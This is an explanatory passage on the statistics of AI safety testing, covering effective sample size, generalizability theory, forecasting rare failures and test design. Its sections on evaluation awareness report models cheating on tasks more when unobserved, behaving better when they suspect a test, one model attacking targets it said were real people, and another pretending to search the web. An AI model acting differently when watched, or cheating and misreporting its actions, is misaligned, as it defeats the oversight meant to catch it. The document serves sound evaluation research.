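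Even the 21% is imprecise, since 9 failures in 43 independent runs are compatible with a true rate between about 11% and 35%. That range covers only chance variation between runs of this exercise with the developer's usual cyber safeguards switched off. The rate in another exercise could fall outside it.

### How many observations a test contains

Testers often write a few scenarios and sample many replies to each. This produces large totals, but replies to the same scenario tend to resemble each other. If each scenario has m samples, the equivalent number of independent observations is

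total samples / (1 + (m − 1) × ICC)

where the ICC is the share of variance that lies between scenarios. For ten scenarios with 100 samples each and an ICC of 0.3, this is 1,000/30.7, or about 33.

| Scenarios | Samples of each | Total samples | Equivalent independent observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 27 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 33 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 33 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 270 |
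| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

With ten scenarios, the first 100 samples provide most of the information and the next 9,900 add almost nothing. Asking someone many questions about anxiety on a single day is limited in the same way. If the model in the second row failed 10% of the time, a tester who treated all 1,000 samples as independent would report a margin of error of about 2 percentage points, when the real margin is about 10.

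The correction is needed only when the ten scenarios represent a larger set of situations. In the rare case where a company uses a model for just those ten tasks, all 1,000 samples count, because there are no other situations to generalise to.

A model that passes every trial in a test may still fail in use. If it fails 1% of the time, it has about a 5% chance of passing 300 independent trials (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049). A clean result from 300 trials therefore can't rule out a failure rate near 1%, which would mean about 10,000 failures in a million conversations. As a rule of thumb, the highest failure rate compatible with n clean independent trials is about 3/n, at 95% confidence.

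If the 300 trials are 30 samples from each of ten scenarios, the result can be much weaker. In the extreme case, a model either always or never fails in a given scenario, so the test amounts to only ten observations. Even if about 26% of all such scenarios produced failures, the test would still have a 5% chance of missing them all. Tuned models can come close to this extreme because tuning often concentrates nearly all the probability on one answer. Testers can't estimate the ICC from a test without failures, because its results have no variance.

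### Generalizability theory

The ICC handles one source of variation at a time. A safety score can also depend on the wording of the prompt, the software around the model, the sample and the grader. Generalizability theory, which educational researchers developed for exams with several questions and examiners, separates these sources in one analysis.

*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) explains the method for scores that language models assign. The researcher first names the object of measurement, which is what the scores should distinguish. Facets are the conditions that could reasonably have been different, such as wordings or runs. A generalizability study, or G-study, estimates how much variance comes from the object, from each facet and from their interactions. A decision study, or D-study, then uses these estimates to predict how reliable a different design would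 be.

Suppose the object is the model, and every model faces the same situations and gives several replies in each. A simple version of the generalizability coefficient is

G = V(model) / [V(model) + V(model × situation)/s + V(residual)/(s × r)]

where V stands for variance, s is the number of situations and r is the number of replies in each. G runs from 0 to 1 and estimates how far the models' order would hold up in other situations of the same kind.

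The interaction, V(model × situation), measures how much the ranking of the models changes with the situation. One model might be careful with medical questions and careless with computer files, while another is the reverse. Extra replies shrink only the last term in the formula, so reducing the error from the interaction requires more situations.

Kishore illustrates this with simulated data, in which three language models grade 120 pieces of student writing, using four wordings of the instructions and five runs of each combination. Repeated runs of a single combination agree closely, at 0.91 to 0.94. But the coefficient for one run of one combination is 0.74 when differences between wordings and between grading models count as error. Five runs of the same combination raise it to 0.78, while four runs spread over two wordings and two models raise it to 0.88. Because Kishore chose the variances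 in the simulation, these figures don't estimate how any real model behaves.

The judge can also limit how well an evaluation measures a model. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) analysed 350,000 scores that language-model judges gave to AI systems. If a judge favours certain systems, adding test questions can't remove the bias, because the same judge marks every answer. On MT-Bench, a test of chat quality, the coefficient for a single judge could never exceed 0.60 when the judge came from a panel of nine, or 0.80 when it came from the six current models on that panel. The limit rose to 0.99 when judges compared two answers instead of scoring each one. These tests measured quality, but safety evaluations also use language models as judges, so they face the same problem.

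### A low coefficient for safety scores

Gringras (2026) applied the theory to safety benchmarks in *Safety Under Scaffolding*. The study scored 60,112 replies from six models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 Maverick. Four benchmarks tested social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with the user's opinions) and whether the model refused the right requests. Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds, which are programs that organise a model's work. One scaffold, map-reduce, splits a task into parts, uses a separate call to the model to answer each part, and merges the answers.

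The generalizability coefficient was 0.251, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.879. Average scores may therefore be nearly useless for ranking models by general safety, or they may be quite good. The interval is wide largely because the calculation uses only five models, leaving out Gemini 3 Pro for lack of usable sycophancy data. Other reasonable analyses produced coefficients of 0, 0.37 and 0.58, all with intervals that included zero.

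The interaction between model and benchmark accounted for about 59% of the variance in this analysis. Models that did relatively well on one kind of safety often did relatively badly on another. This resembles the if-then profiles that Mischel and Shoda found in children. But sycophancy and social bias are different problems, so the result may mean that "safety" isn't a single trait, rather than that the benchmarks measure it badly.

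Gringras projects that a study with 8 scaffolds and 12 benchmarks would have a coefficient of 0.51. Nearly all of the improvement would come from the added benchmarks. If the interaction between model and benchmark were the only source of error, tripling the number of benchmarks alone would cut the error to a third and raise the coefficient to 0.50. On the same assumption, reaching 0.8 would take about 48 benchmarks.

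Averages also hid large effects of the scaffolds. The choice of scaffold explained only 0.5% of the variance across all the data, but map-reduce lowered Opus 4.6's score on the sycophancy questions by 16.8 percentage points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. The choice of scaffold changed DeepSeek V3.2's score on the truthfulness benchmark by up to 47.5 points.

Part of the map-reduce effect comes from question format, because splitting a task usually removed the multiple-choice options from its parts. When Gringras gave models the same questions with and without options, scores typically differed by 5 to 20 points. Gringras also scored the two formats differently, so the gap isn't due only to a change in the models' behaviour.

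Gringras set the temperature to 0 for every model that allowed it. The study samples situations well, but because of this setting it gives little information about how replies vary within a situation. It can't show whether a model that fails does so in every conversation or in one out of twenty.

### A test is also a situation

Models now often suspect that they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) reports that several properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening. Its technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the researchers expected. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

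In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) criticises Anthropic for not measuring evaluation invariance well enough. A model has this property if it behaves the same whether or not it recognises that a situation may be a test. In its report on Mythos 5.2, Anthropic says that awareness of a test shaped a choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. A judge model made these assessments using evidence from the tested model's internal states. As cheema points out, the figure does not show whether the awareness made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

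A simple, direct experiment is to run the same task with and without telling the model that it is being tested. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, did this with a task that tempts models to cheat, adding a sentence that said the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the sentence and 7% with it, while Fable 5.1 only dropped from 57% to 53%. The work took a few days and covered one environment, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

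Knowing that it is being evaluated doesn't always make a model perform better. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety evaluations and in similar situations from real use, and all six did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation measured shifted its success rate substantially, in opposite directions for correct and incorrect descriptions. What a model believes is being tested is therefore more relevant than whether it believes it is being tested.

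If a model behaves differently when it believes it is being tested, its measured failure rate will be biased, and running more tests will make the estimate more precise without correcting the bias. Suppose a model behaves badly 1% of the time when it believes it is being tested and 10% of the time otherwise. If it believes this in 95% of test runs and 5% of real conversations, testers will measure a failure rate of about 1.5%, while the rate for users will be about 9.6%.

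Conventional tests are easy to recognise. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify transcripts as tests or real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each group of conventional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. This measures how well a model can detect tests when asked, not whether it recognises them unprompted while working on a task. According to *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, the testing organisation Apollo Research saw so much evaluation awareness in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 that it expected to learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

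Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, advise against discarding a failure because the model reasoned that nothing was real. In simulated versions of the July incident, Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for believing that its targets were part of the exercise. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Bad behaviour from a model that suspects a test is therefore still important evidence of a fault, although good behaviour from such a model is weak evidence of how it will act elsewhere.

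### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A model that handles millions of conversations will show behaviours that are unlikely to appear in a test of a few thousand. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict these behaviours from the test. They estimate each query's elicitation probability, the chance that any one reply to it will be bad, instead of recording whether the query produced a bad reply. A query that produces no bad replies in ten samples may still have an elicitation probability of 1 in 1,000.

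These probabilities lead to different measures of risk. The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among all the queries. The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one bad reply if every query receives a single reply:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Total risk can be high even if each query is very unlikely to get a bad reply. If the chance is 1 in 100,000 per query, a million queries would produce about ten bad replies.

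To forecast the worst-query risk, Jones and colleagues take the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test and fit a straight line between −ln(−ln p) and the logarithm of the number of queries. This form comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima such as the worst flood in a century. A straight line implies that −ln p shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

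In an invented example, the worst of 100 queries has a probability of 10⁻⁴ and the worst of 1,000 has 10⁻³. The exponent went from −4 to −3, so the forecast multiplies it by 0.75 for each further tenfold increase in queries.

| Queries | Exponent | Forecast probability for the worst query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −4 | 0.01% (measured) |
| 1,000 | −3 | 0.1% (measured) |
| 10,000 | −2.25 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 | −1.69 | 2.1% |
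| 1,000,000 | −1.27 | 5.4% |

Even if nearly every reply in a test was safe, the results can predict that a large deployment will include a query that gets an unsafe reply one time in twenty.

Jones and colleagues checked such forecasts against much larger samples, for behaviours that included giving dangerous chemical information and seeking power. When they used 900 queries to predict the risk at 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. In a wider set of tests on worst-query risk, 72% were that close, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so some forecasts missed by far more. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted the whole distribution.

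Forecasts that are accurate to within a factor of ten are useful for deciding where to look, but they are a weak basis for declaring a model safe. They depend on only ten data points and assume that test queries come from the same distribution as real ones. Attackers who adapt to what they see would break that assumption. So would a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test, because the elicitation probabilities would then describe its behaviour in tests rather than in deployment.

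### A test for a distribution of states

Testers should first specify the full deployed system they are measuring, including the version of the weights, the system prompt, the tools and the sampling settings, and limit their conclusions to that system. A name like "Claude" or "GPT" is too vague, because the same weights can behave differently under another system prompt or scaffold. To make a claim about the weights alone, a company has to treat system prompts and scaffolds as sources of variation and test several of each.

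Williams and colleagues offer a practical source of test situations. They took real conversations with an earlier model, removed everything after a randomly chosen user message, and had the new model write the next reply. Across 60 combinations of misbehaviour and model release, the predicted and actual rates of misbehaviour had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The method also deals with much of the problem of models recognising that they are being tested, because the detector labelled only 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real ones.

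The simulation's largest error for GPT-5.4 was in predicting how often the model would pretend to search the web while using the browser as a calculator. It predicted 1.7 such replies per 100,000, but the real rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated and real software environments, which developers could fix. Outside researchers can't use private conversations, but predictions based on a public collection of older ChatGPT conversations were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for recent private data.

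Most of the test should consist of new situations, with only enough replies in each to estimate how much they vary. The best number of replies depends on costs. If writing a scenario costs c times as much as sampling one reply, the most informative number per scenario is

√(c × (1 − ICC)/ICC)

With c at 50 and an ICC of 0.3, the best number of replies per scenario is about 11. The test with ten scenarios and 100 replies to each would cost as much as 1,500 replies. For slightly less, the tester could write 24 scenarios and sample 11 replies to each, which would raise the equivalent number of independent observations from 33 to 66.

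Some of the conversations have to be long, because a single reply can't show whether a bad state lasts and persona drift appears only over many turns. Williams and colleagues generated only one new reply per conversation and saw no meaningful improvement when they tried several in early experiments, but that may be true only of average rates. Testers can check whether the model recovers by using the within-conversation test with fixed user messages that continue after the first failure.

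Testers should also measure how a model's awareness of being tested affects its behavior. For a subset of situations, they can run matched versions that differ only in how much they resemble a test, or in what the test appears to measure, and report the difference in results. A small difference would make the other results more trustworthy. If the difference is large, the headline rate needs a warning, no matter how many samples it is based on.

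The report should then give more than an average. It should include:

- the failure rate per action and per conversation
- the variance between situations, between conversations and between replies
- the failure rate in the worst situations, with a forecast for the scale of the planned deployment
- the highest failure rate that the data can't exclude, even if nothing went wrong

In Anand's audit of 628 papers, fewer than one in four reported whether the researchers had run their evaluation more than once, and only 46% to 67% reported any uncertainty. Repeated runs can mislead if the software caches replies. In Anand's own experiment, a cache at first returned the earlier reply for 99.8% of the repeats, which would have made every judge look perfectly consistent.

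An evaluation result is no longer reliable once the system changes, because even narrow fine-tuning can change how a model behaves in general, as emergent misalignment shows. After any further tuning, testers should repeat the old situations for a precise comparison and add new ones in case the training data covered the old ones. They should also recheck unchanged models occasionally. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more within one model's deployment than between one model and the next, although changes to the system prompt may explain some of that variation.

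### Cost, human concepts and the worst case

Such a test costs more than a standard benchmark, and agent tasks can be expensive to run even once. A developer with a fixed budget can still gain a lot by spending less of it on repeated replies and more on new situations, as the example with 24 scenarios shows. It is harder to save money on long conversations, so a small team may have to choose between many short situations and a few long ones, and it should then claim less about whatever it left out.

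Psychologists developed much of this theory for people, but the arithmetic also works for models because variance within and between conversations exists whether or not a model has a personality. The generalizability coefficient compares the variance between models with the error, so if five models were equally safe, it would be zero however precisely testers measured them. It also treats those five as a random sample from a population of models, which is hard to make sense of when a few companies build most of them.

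For a decision about one model, the error in its own failure rate is more relevant than its rank. Anand makes a similar choice for statistical reasons, mainly reporting the smallest difference between two systems that a test can detect. The uncertainty in that figure was about 7%, compared with over 100% for the variance between systems, on which the coefficient depends. Gringras's 0.251 is therefore a good reason to distrust rankings by a combined safety score, but it does not measure how safe any model is.

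A more serious limit of random sampling is that it can miss the worst cases. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a catastrophic failure occurring once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. Attackers also choose their prompts deliberately. If the right prompt can bring back a rare behaviour, as Wolf and colleagues argue, a random sample of ordinary conversations is a poor way to find it. Developers therefore still need people and programs to search specifically for failures.

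A search for failures shows that a failure is possible but not how often users will meet it. Testers can combine a search with an estimate of the overall failure rate if they record how they chose the situations. Suppose 1% of real conversations are of a risky kind, and a team tests 1,000 risky and 1,000 ordinary ones, finding 50 failures among the risky conversations and none among the ordinary ones. The raw failure rate is 2.5%, but weighting each group by its share of real use gives 0.05%. The ordinary conversations could still have a failure rate of up to 0.3%, about six times that estimate, so the team should test more of them if it wants a more precise overall rate. If it is worried about attackers, it should study the 50 failures it has already found.
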